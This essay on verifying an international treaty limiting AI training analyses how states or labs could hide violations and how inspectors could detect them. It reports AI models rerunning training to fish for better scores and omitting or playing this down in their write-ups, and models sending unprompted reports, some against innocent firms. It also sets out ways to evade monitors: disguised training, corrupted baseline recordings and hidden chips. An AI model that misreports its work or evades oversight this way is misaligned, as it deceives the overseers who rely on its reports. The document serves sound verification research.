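All these penalties depend on a government that wants to enforce them. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. German prosecutors brought their own charges, but they would have been much less likely to do so if the German government had ordered the deception.

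If a government tells a lab to understate its computing, the executive who signs the declaration is following orders, and an employee who reveals the truth may be guilty of disclosing state secrets. A domestic fine would go to the government that ordered the lie, which could quietly refund it. Other countries could impose sanctions or leave the treaty, but they would first need evidence, and they could not expect that government's courts or police to help them find it.

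The corporate fraud figures probably overstate how often a state's false declarations would be detected. About two-thirds of frauds at listed companies seem to go undetected, even though investors have money at stake and courts can seize company records. A state can withhold documents from everyone and threaten potential witnesses, as the Soviet Union did to protect its biological weapons programme. However, rival intelligence services watch states much more closely than they watch an ordinary company's accounts.

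Domestic penalties would still matter when a company deceives its own government. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make it a crime for people on its territory to do anything the convention prohibits, and an AI treaty could likewise require members to criminalize false declarations. A government that intended to comply would have good reason to enforce such a law, because a company's lie could make the government's own declaration false.

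The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by the government should be enough for companies. Software-based proofs could supplement the auditors, and a company would find these hard to fake without physically tampering with equipment in its own data centers. The AI Futures Project thinks a company is unlikely to do this, but a government could interfere with the machines or their supply chain. The group therefore wants an international agreement to include more robust hardware-based checks, such as network taps, and perhaps to give auditors more access than companies would have to grant at home.

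## Work done by AI agents in place of staff

Until recently, anyone breaking a treaty on a large scale would have needed many skilled people, each a possible witness. AI agents can now do part of that work. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, writing code, running it and using the results to decide what to do next. Employees replaced by agents never see the breach, so only a few people may know about a project that hundreds would once have known about, even if nobody has tried to hide it.

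### How few people a large project can need

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model formalised Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. They wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Mathematicians had long wanted to do this and expected it to take years. One held a five-year grant for the job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic says the only mathematical input from people was an occasional high-level instruction from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as which theorem to finish soon.

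Besides those instructions, Peng contributed Prove2Me, a platform designed with collaborators at Columbia University. The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project, and they succeeded only after moving to the platform. By November, agents could manage without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with general-purpose tools and no researcher directing them. One agent led and divided the work among the other 999. They had a head start, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier run.

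Agents can also write large programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip. The project cost about $20,000.

These tasks suit agents unusually well because a computer can quickly check whether a step in a proof is valid or a program runs. Experiments in AI research give slower and noisier feedback, and agents have done much worse at them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and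 adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Two newer models that already knew the human method also failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

For now, a lab could not safely leave forbidden research to agents alone. Forbidden training may be easier to automate, since a run above a compute threshold can use published methods. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes OpenAI's figures from November, which also show agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Agents' success with training runs matters most here, because the people who watch a run are well placed to notice that it is larger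 than it should be.

Agents can also reduce the number of witnesses long before they replace everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A pilot with one task can't show that the same would hold for a whole project, but if it did, the project would need little more than half the staff.

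OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and decided which projects to scale up. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also noticed that its researchers were asking one another for help less often. Posts to one of the main internal support channels fell, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Employees learn what other teams are doing partly through such conversations. If a researcher on a secret project asks an agent to fix a broken experiment, no colleague from another team has the chance to question why the experiment is so big.

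*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work in November and none met its standard for employees. But these limits may not last long enough for a treaty to rely on them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so inspectors may not know how many people a violation requires.

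### The argument from lost cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more general worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about seizing power rather than breaking treaties. Anyone who wants to take over a country has so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working. These people can refuse, so a leader can attempt only what enough of them will go along with. If AI systems can do the same jobs and obey whoever controls them, the leader no longer needs those people's cooperation.

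The argument applies fairly directly to treaties. Staff who dislike a forbidden project can argue, work slowly, resign or report it. Managers therefore have to persuade, deceive or frighten them, which gets harder as the project grows. They don't have to do this with agents that simply follow instructions. Replacing staff with such agents removes potential informants, and also people whose refusal could stop the project even if nobody outside heard about it.

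Replacing staff with AI agents removes more of a check where staff were freer to refuse. Thousands of scientists worked on Soviet biological weapons for years without stopping the programme, so replacing them with machines would mainly have reduced the KGB's work in policing them. The loss would be greater at a company whose researchers can find another job within weeks and sometimes criticise their employer in public. Automation could make such a company more like a secretive state, at least in that its leaders would depend less on their employees' consent.

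AI models refuse some harmful requests, but an agent may not refuse a forbidden training run, because it looks like ordinary engineering unless the agent knows what the company has declared. A developer that controls a model can also retrain it until it complies.

### Who is still needed

Even a highly automated lab needs people to maintain its machines. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or one every three hours. Faulty hardware probably caused more than three-quarters of them. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and the run needed significant manual intervention only three times, but people still have to replace broken chips.

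A technician who handles the chip may not know what it was computing. Similarly, the sellers, shippers and banks involved in a secret purchase of several thousand processors know that a sale took place, but probably not what the buyer wants the chips for. A lab that misuses chips it has already bought and declared doesn't need to involve any of them.

The people who set the goals understand the project best, but they also ordered the breach. Automation tends to remove the mid-level researchers, who know enough to recognise a violation and have not necessarily chosen to commit one.

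Suppose a project employs 100 researchers and 40 technicians, and only the researchers understand it. With the illustrative 1% yearly rate of reporting used earlier, the chance of a report within a year is 63%. If agents replace the researchers and three managers remain, the chance falls to 3%. If someone taught the technicians to recognise a violation, it would rise to about 35%. Teaching them is easier for a hidden data center, where the building itself is suspicious, than for forbidden work inside a declared one.

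Labs also employ people to supervise agents, who could become witnesses. But much of this supervision is automated too. In the experiment that Martin describes, software checked every command before it ran and reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. A monitor built to catch sabotage or hacking would not be designed to flag an agent that obediently carried out an order that the treaty forbids.

### AI systems as witnesses

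An agent might make a good witness in some respects, because it sees the code and the results and has no career to lose. But it may fail to recognise a breach, because one of 999 helpers sees only a small part of the work and has probably never seen the declaration. It also needs a way to tell someone. The agents in Martin's experiment had no internet access, a sensible precaution that would also have prevented them from reporting to any outside body.

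Some models have tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic described one case in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks. In a test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company and was told to act boldly on its values. It found evidence of falsified trial data and emailed US regulators.

Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues studied this behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), using a range of staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally made reports much more common, while a harder task, more tools or a detailed workflow made them rarer. This is discouraging for a treaty, since the violator chooses the instructions and the workflow, and an efficient lab would want to give its agents demanding tasks and detailed workflows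 anyway.

Models also report innocent people. In October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models with Petri, a tool that automatically places models in invented situations. Some of them tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were partly following a familiar story about corporate wrongdoing. Staged tests like these show that false reports happen, but not how often they would happen in real workplaces.

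Even a low rate of false reports could be a problem. Suppose a lab's agents complete a million tasks a month, of which 100 involve a real breach. If they report half of those and mistakenly report 0.1% of the rest, inspectors receive 50 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Inspectors might cope if checking a report took ten minutes, but nobody could carry out 1,050 challenge inspections a month.

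Reports of the same event from many copies of a model would not necessarily be stronger evidence than one report, because the copies should not count as independent witnesses. They have the same training, so they may all misread a document in the same way or all stay silent for the same reason.

Developers have their own reasons to discourage such reports. In its constitution for Claude, which was published in January 2026 and describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing" for now. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct could be justified in principle, but it doubts that Claude's judgement is good enough yet, thinks mistakes could do serious harm, and notes that society has no established way to handle reports from AIs. Claude may still object or decline to take part. Customers would presumably also hesitate to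 give confidential files to a model that might send them to the police.

These objections mostly apply to reports that nobody has authorised. A treaty could set up an authorised channel, with trained people who check each report before acting on it. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggested that AI systems should obey the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Having several recipients would make it harder for a guilty chief executive to suppress a report.

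Having AI models report violations seems most useful when a developer's model is working for somebody else, or when a few employees misuse it without the leadership's knowledge. It is much weaker against the developer itself, which could train a version that never reports. A government could do the same with a model whose parameters anyone can download. *AI-Enabled Coups* raises a related danger, that a model might be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the whole organisation. Inspectors would need to know which model was doing the work and how it had been trained before they could take any reassurance from the lack of a report.

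### Agents' records as evidence

An agent can help inspectors without accusing anyone, because it normally leaves a written record of its instructions, its commands and often its reasoning. The 1,000 agents in the experiment claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. An improper order that a manager could give an employee aloud usually exists as text when it is given to an agent. These records could replace some of the evidence about intent that human insiders would have provided. The logs of computing jobs in a company's disclosures may not contain that evidence.

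The records can also include things that the agents' own reports omit or play down. Both models in Epoch AI's test repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described these repeats in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye found this out because they could read the transcripts. An inspector who received only the write-ups would have misunderstood the research.

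A treaty could require developers to keep the full records of agents that work on AI research or training for several years, and to let inspectors search them. In a partial precedent, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. This requirement probably wouldn't cover a lab's internal research agents, because the act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

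Storage should not be a serious obstacle. The agents in the first Fermat project produced about six billion tokens, or very roughly 4.5 billion words. That text takes up about 24 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. But one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 150 years to read it, so inspectors would have to search with AI tools and read a small selection themselves. They would also need to agree on how to protect the trade secrets and customer data that such a search would expose.

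The developer usually controls the records and decides who sees them. For the Fermat project, Anthropic chose which parts of the agents' reasoning to publish in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. That is reasonable for a mathematical result, but an inspector could not rely on excerpts chosen by the company under inspection. Outside evaluators can get more access, with conditions. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it see the model's raw reasoning, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

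A treaty body would need the right to see the records and to report a violation without the developer's permission. Because whoever holds the records can alter or delete them, it would also want someone else to keep an early copy. If the lab rents its computers or uses another company's model, the supplier may already hold part of the record, although some contracts forbid suppliers to keep customers' data. A government that runs its own model in its own data center might hold every copy. Inspectors could still compare the records it hands over with the computing it has declared, and ask for an explanation if, for example, a cluster declared to have run thousands of agents for a month produced only a few pages of text.

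## Checking independently what the chips did

Every computation draws power, takes time and usually moves data along cables, whether or not an employee is watching. Inspectors could measure these and compare them with what the operator has declared. The measurements would replace a witness's testimony about what a cluster was doing and for how long, but not about why.

### Counting and locating the chips

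Inspectors can't use sensors to measure chips they don't know exist, so they have to start with an inventory. The draft agreement's register is a weak basis for one because the state being checked fills it in, so inspectors need other figures to compare it with. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and they know how many they have made and who bought them. If a manufacturer's records show 1,000 chips going to a data hall where the state has registered 900, inspectors can ask about the other 100.

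Inspectors would also have to check that registered chips are still where the register places them, but a random sample is enough. Suppose a state has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Chips could also help inspectors check the chips' locations remotely. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that is meant to stay inside it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the location down to a region, though probably not to a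 building. The check fails if someone can copy the key out of the chip, and a chip that is switched off can't reply. Nvidia's H100 and later data-center chips already hold such a key and can sign a random number. By December 2025, Nvidia had reportedly built software that uses these signatures and the response times to check where a chip is.

None of this helps much with chips that a state has built or bought in secret. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that intelligence agencies have historically estimated hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, with a median error of 15%. It predicts that computing will be easier to count than missiles, but that it would still be hard to rule out that a government had diverted 5% of its chips to secret sites. If a country owned a million H100s, 5% would be 50,000. At half their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could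 complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level that the draft agreement bans, in about 11 hours, and even perfect monitoring of the other 95% would not detect it.

### Network taps and recomputation

For chips that are in the inventory, the most direct check is recomputation, which means repeating a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware to see whether the result matches. Inspectors first need a record of the work that the operator can't rewrite later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing network taps on every wire that carries data into or out of a data center. The check would then work roughly as follows:

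1. Each tap calculates a hash of the data that passes through it. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them. The operator can't substitute other data, because the hashes would not match.
3. The operator sends the data to a closed facility, where computers run the declared model on the recorded inputs.
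4. The inspectors learn whether the outputs match, but don't get to see the model or the customers' messages.

The United States and China would each suspect the other's computers of giving false answers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya (2026) suggests that each side supply machines it trusts. Both sets of machines would repeat the work and the parties would compare the answers, so they would never need to agree on a chip that both trust. Cankaya also wants the fast hardware that repeats the work to be separate from the devices that compare results and control what information leaves the building. Those devices can be very simple, which should make them easier to check for tampering.

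Checking a random sample of outputs takes much less work than checking all of them. If 0.1% of a data center's outputs did not come from the declared model, checking 3,000 random outputs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The same number of checks would be enough whether the data center produced a million outputs or a trillion.

This calculation assumes that honest work always matches, which it often doesn't. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can lead a model to produce a different word, which changes the rest of the reply. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and undeclared work could be among them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that current prototypes leave about 1% of outputs unexplained, and that this should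 be below 0.01% before anyone relies on recomputation alone.

Engineers working on a different problem have shown that exact agreement is possible. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's attempts at a task and another uses them to update the model, and training can become unstable if the two calculate slightly different numbers. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that they made two such programs agree to the last bit on an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though this slowed text generation by 8.7%. An operator might accept that slowdown under a treaty. But the researchers matched two programs within one training system, whereas inspectors may have to match an operator's machines with their own, which could use chips from another manufacturer.

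A matching sample also doesn't show what else the chips did. Inspectors could estimate this by measuring how much computing the sampled requests need, scaling that up to all the declared requests, and comparing the total with what the chips can supply. Suppose a group of 100 chips supplies 2,400 GPU-hours a day, and repeating a sample suggests that the declared requests would have taken 2,300. That leaves at most 100 GPU-hours, about 4%, for anything else. If the declared requests would have taken only 1,500, the operator would have to explain the other 900. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes this sort of accounting and physical monitoring of the site among several extra defences.

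The components mostly exist, but nobody has combined them into a system that a treaty body could install. The LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools for verification aren't ready to deploy.

### Limits on communication between groups of chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by slowing down the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training one model have to keep combining their results. A model that answers customers could still run, because it only has to receive and send text.

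Sending one full update of a 100-billion-parameter model requires moving about 200 gigabytes. The fast cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, so this takes half a second. At ordinary internet speeds, about 100 megabytes a second, it would take 33 minutes. Under a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, it would take 23 days, and a thousand such updates would take 63 years. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that serving customers might still be possible under that limit. It estimates from Google's traffic in 2025 that a rack with the capacity of about 100 H100s receives only about 20 kilobytes of text a second.

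Inspectors could check the limit on data passing between racks with simple devices on the cables, without looking at the content. Compliance would show only that racks are not exchanging enough data to train together in the usual way, not that no training is taking place. Researchers keep finding training methods that need less communication, so the protection will weaken over time. The limit also wouldn't prevent training inside a single rack, and a rack of 100 H100s at half speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little under eight months.

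Regularly wiping the chips' memory would interrupt such long projects. The operator would have to fill the memory with random data generated from a number the inspectors know. The inspectors would then ask a few chips for particular pieces of the data. Generating the data takes time, so a chip can answer quickly only if it has already stored those pieces, and a memory full of random data has no room for an undeclared model. After the check, the operator would reload the approved model and resume work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for a wipe every few minutes, but in a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

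The post rates how feasible these measures would be if states had a year to prepare. The ratings are rough, since they come from about a week's work.

| Measure | Could states install it securely within a year? |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting the fast cables between racks | Yes |
| Limiting the data rate | Yes, to about 100 kilobytes a second |
| Recomputing sampled outputs | Probably, though perhaps with about 1% of traffic unexplained |
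| Wiping memory | Perhaps not |
| Checking that declared work accounts for nearly all the computing or memory | Probably, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version |

### Measuring the electric current

A chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model and when it serves one. An inspector can record the current with a probe clamped around the power cable, without access to the model or the data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested this on a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings covered 17 AI models during serving and three kinds of training, along with 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. A classifier that learned from these recordings identified training with 97% accuracy in model families that were not in its examples. Against one kind of disguise that was also not in the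 examples, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but an additional test raised it to at least 98%.

Inspectors who rely on examples of cheating have to anticipate how people will cheat. In the November 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, Kimpson instead trained the monitor only on permitted work, which meant serving a model or leaving the chip idle, and had it treat anything else as suspicious. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the monitor on normal patterns and another to set how unusual a reading had to be before the monitor flagged it. The monitor examined the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows looked abnormal.

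Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes among ordinary serving. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

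The false alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm came while it was idle. It served a model for less than half an hour, so the true rate during serving could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large data center. With 100,000 chips and a probe on each, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or look only for alarms that persist, and Kimpson did not test either method on more than one chip.

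An alarm means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared, which could be training a model but could also be a scientific simulation or an honest mistake. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which isn't itself a violation.

The method depends on recordings of permitted work, which can be flawed in two ways. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would quickly notice. When Kimpson mixed training into the recordings, the monitor began to miss hidden training but still raised no alarm on declared work, so an inspector would have seen no sign of a problem. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold was enough to hide one kind of training completely.

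Inspectors could guard against this by supervising the recordings and making sure that the operator can't train anything during them. Kimpson also recommends spreading the recordings over several days, because a monitor based on a single session flagged 29% of ordinary serving on other days. Inspectors could then test the monitor by running training themselves, but that training has to resemble the kind they want to detect. The corrupted monitor that missed one kind of hidden training still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test that used only ordinary training would have made it look reliable.

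All the AI work in the experiment used a model with 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of many frontier models. The operator could not touch the probe and did not adapt the disguises to the monitor, though a government probably would. A company that serves many models would also have to record each kind of work it does. The experiment is impressive evidence that the signal exists and is strong, but it can't show how well the method would work in a data center. Kimpson concludes only that such sensing, together with operators' declarations, might offer a practical route to verification. Other research by Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power measurements can put a much tighter limit on hidden computing if inspectors can also repeat the declared work.

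### Proving which model produced an output

Recomputation requires operators to give a model to a facility that they may not trust. Cryptography can avoid this. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that can prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users have no way to tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for or from a cheaper substitute. It suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

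The company running the model first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to that exact version. For each reply, its software turns the whole calculation into a very large set of equations that hold only if every step is correct, and compresses them into a short proof. Whoever checks the proof tests the equations at points the company could not predict, so a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

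Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the initial commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Each request of 1,024 tokens needs a proof of about 19 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can check in about 17 seconds without access to the weights.

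The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. It is still far faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve. Proving every reply would be too expensive for any company, but a company could prove a random sample. Proving 1% of replies would nearly double its GPU use, and proving 0.1% would add 7 to 10%. Repeating a reply takes about as much computation as producing it did, so recomputation needs far less than a proof if the parties can agree on a facility. Cankaya treats proofs like these as a backup plan, to be adopted if they become good enough.

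Errors in the software could also undermine the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the method accepts only true statements. But as Pogorelec notes, the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, its Lean version and the code people run all describe the same system. Someone still has to check that by hand. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

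After evaluators test a model and find it safe, they could use FlashProve to confirm that the company is still serving that model and hasn't replaced it with a stronger one. But a company could provide valid proofs for all its replies while training a forbidden model on other chips, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of its computing.

### Whether to check only the serving of models

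Recomputation and FlashProve both work best on inference, the serving of models. Each reply is a short calculation with fixed weights, and inspectors can check it separately. A training run is a single chain of calculations that may last for months, and the weights change at every step. Some researchers therefore want to start with a simpler rule, under which monitored chips may only serve approved models and inspectors check only that they do. According to *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), the verification plan of AI 2040 explicitly proposes starting this way and adding verified training later.

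This order would greatly reduce what governments lose by signing. If states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. David (in Somerville) argues that verification tools would let the data centers turn back on. Companies could then keep their customers, and hospitals could keep their software. The post's author acknowledges not being an expert, but the argument doesn't depend on technical details.

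One objection is that serving a model and training one have become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. NVIDIA (2026) describes inference as what drives the process, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that most of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts and scoring them. A data center could therefore do most of the work of a training run while appearing only to serve a model.

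Recomputation can help detect reinforcement learning, because the training keeps changing the model, and a changed model's outputs should no longer match those of the approved one. But the check has to be very accurate, and the same post concludes that current prototypes would hardly slow such training. Any one of three stricter measures probably would, at least with today's algorithms: accounting for more than 95% of the computing or memory, wiping memory every few minutes, or leaving less than 0.01% of outputs unexplained. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that worked under these restrictions, but perhaps much less if AI systems were doing the research. In a later note, the author was more optimistic that engineers could develop these measures at short notice.

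Lui raises a different problem, that serving-only verification suits little besides a full pause on training. If a treaty allows some training, as the draft agreement does, inspectors have to check how much takes place, and they can't do that with a rule that treats all training as a violation. Lui accepts that verifying limits on training is arguably harder, but it would let useful research continue. Lui wants researchers to keep serving-only verification as an option without putting most of their technical and political effort into it.

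A treaty could confine permitted training to a few sites with permanent inspectors and allow all other sites only to serve trained models. Most chips would then need only the simpler check for serving. This would suit large companies better than universities, which would have to send their experiments to an approved site. Starting with checks on serving seems sensible, as long as the parties don't write a treaty that their inspectors can't verify.

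### Which hidden breaches leave a physical trace

A developer who splits one training run into twelve declared jobs would find it harder to present them as separate if inspectors had their own record of the work. Cankaya's design links each pass of data through a model to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. Inspectors could add up the operations without relying on the developer's totals, and recomputing the start of a job would require its starting weights. A current probe would help little, because the developer has declared every job as training and the probe's readings would match that declaration.

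Probes are more useful against a false total. If an executive had declared 60,000 busy chips idle, the current they drew would reveal the lie even if only four people knew about it. Measurement wouldn't catch a company that mislabels its projects, though, because an experiment that makes a model more capable may use exactly the same operations as one that makes it safer.

None of these measurements depends on the number of employees. A training run draws the same current whether 100 researchers or 1,000 agents supervise it, so measurement may be most valuable where automation has removed the staff who might have reported a breach.

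Checking what the chips did doesn't detect the use of better algorithms. Suppose a lab has permission for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and uses a method that makes each operation three times as productive. The chips perform the declared number of operations, the current looks normal, and the recomputed sample matches. An inspector who reads the code might notice a technique that isn't on the approved list, but would have to understand what it does. The research behind the technique may have taken a few hours on eight H100s, and a cluster that small doesn't have to be in the inventory.

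## Testing what the models can do

A better algorithm may leave no trace in the records of what the chips did, but it should make the finished model more capable. In the last example, a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP using the method that is three times as efficient should produce a model about as good as an ordinary one trained with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, an amount the draft agreement would ban. Inspectors who tested the model could notice the extra capability without knowing anything about the method.

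A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. Evaluators often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as programming problems or science questions. Scher and Thiergart call evaluations a more direct measure of progress than compute thresholds. Evaluations could also reveal that a lab had breached a capability limit without its own staff noticing.

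### What a treaty evaluation would need

Inspectors would need a list of every capable model a lab has, including those it never releases. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A rule that covered only released models would have missed it. Inspectors could check the list against compute records. If a cluster spent six weeks on a training run and the list contained no model from it, they could ask what had happened to the result. The treaty would also have to define a model, because labs save many intermediate versions during training and could leave the best one off the list by calling it an unfinished experiment.

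A lab might submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the tests and the everyday service in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can sign a fingerprint of the model it is running. Matching fingerprints would show that the two models were the same. When they wrote in 2024, Nvidia's version worked only on a single chip, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve could serve the same purpose, but they require a lot of computing.

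Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, which would change its fingerprint. Inspectors would therefore have to repeat the tests after each change or rely on a secure record showing that the changes were small.

Both sides would also have secrets to protect. The developer wouldn't want a rival state to copy its model's weights, and the evaluators wouldn't want the developer to see their questions in advance. Scher and Thiergart consider testing in a data center that both sides trust, or having inspectors watch while the developer's staff run the tests. In the longer term, the two governments might jointly build an AI system that examines the model without revealing its secrets. A fixed set of questions is the easiest test to secure, but thorough evaluators may also want to train the model further or study its internal workings, which would expose more of it.

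The parties would then have to agree on tests that stay informative as models improve. Many benchmarks become too easy within months or years, and once every strong model scores close to 100%, the scores no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A treaty body could use the same approach to replace old tests with harder ones and still compare new models with old ones, if enough models had taken both tests.

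A model can be stronger in one area than its overall score suggests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar in overall ability to an American model from December 2025 but matched one from February 2026 in hacking. A treaty concerned with hacking or biological weapons would need separate tests for each.

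MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed progress.

### Comparing performance with declared compute

Test results could also help inspectors check a declaration. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP and a lab declares a run of 5 × 10^24 (these numbers are invented). The model performs like models from a year earlier that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lab seems to have needed only a tenth of the compute. If publicly known methods became three times as efficient during that year, they explain a factor of three and leave a factor of about 3.3 unexplained.

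The lab may have used 3.3 times as much compute as it declared, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be a breach. It may instead have found a better algorithm, which a compute cap allows but a limit on research might not. Or it may have trained the model on a stronger model's outputs or put more of its compute into reinforcement learning.

The threefold figure is also so uncertain that there may be nothing to explain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Ho and colleagues estimate it from their combined capability scale. The table shows the same calculation with these two estimates and the 2024 estimate discussed earlier. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, except in the last row, which gives the spread across three model families.

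| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain from better algorithms | Part of the tenfold gap left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
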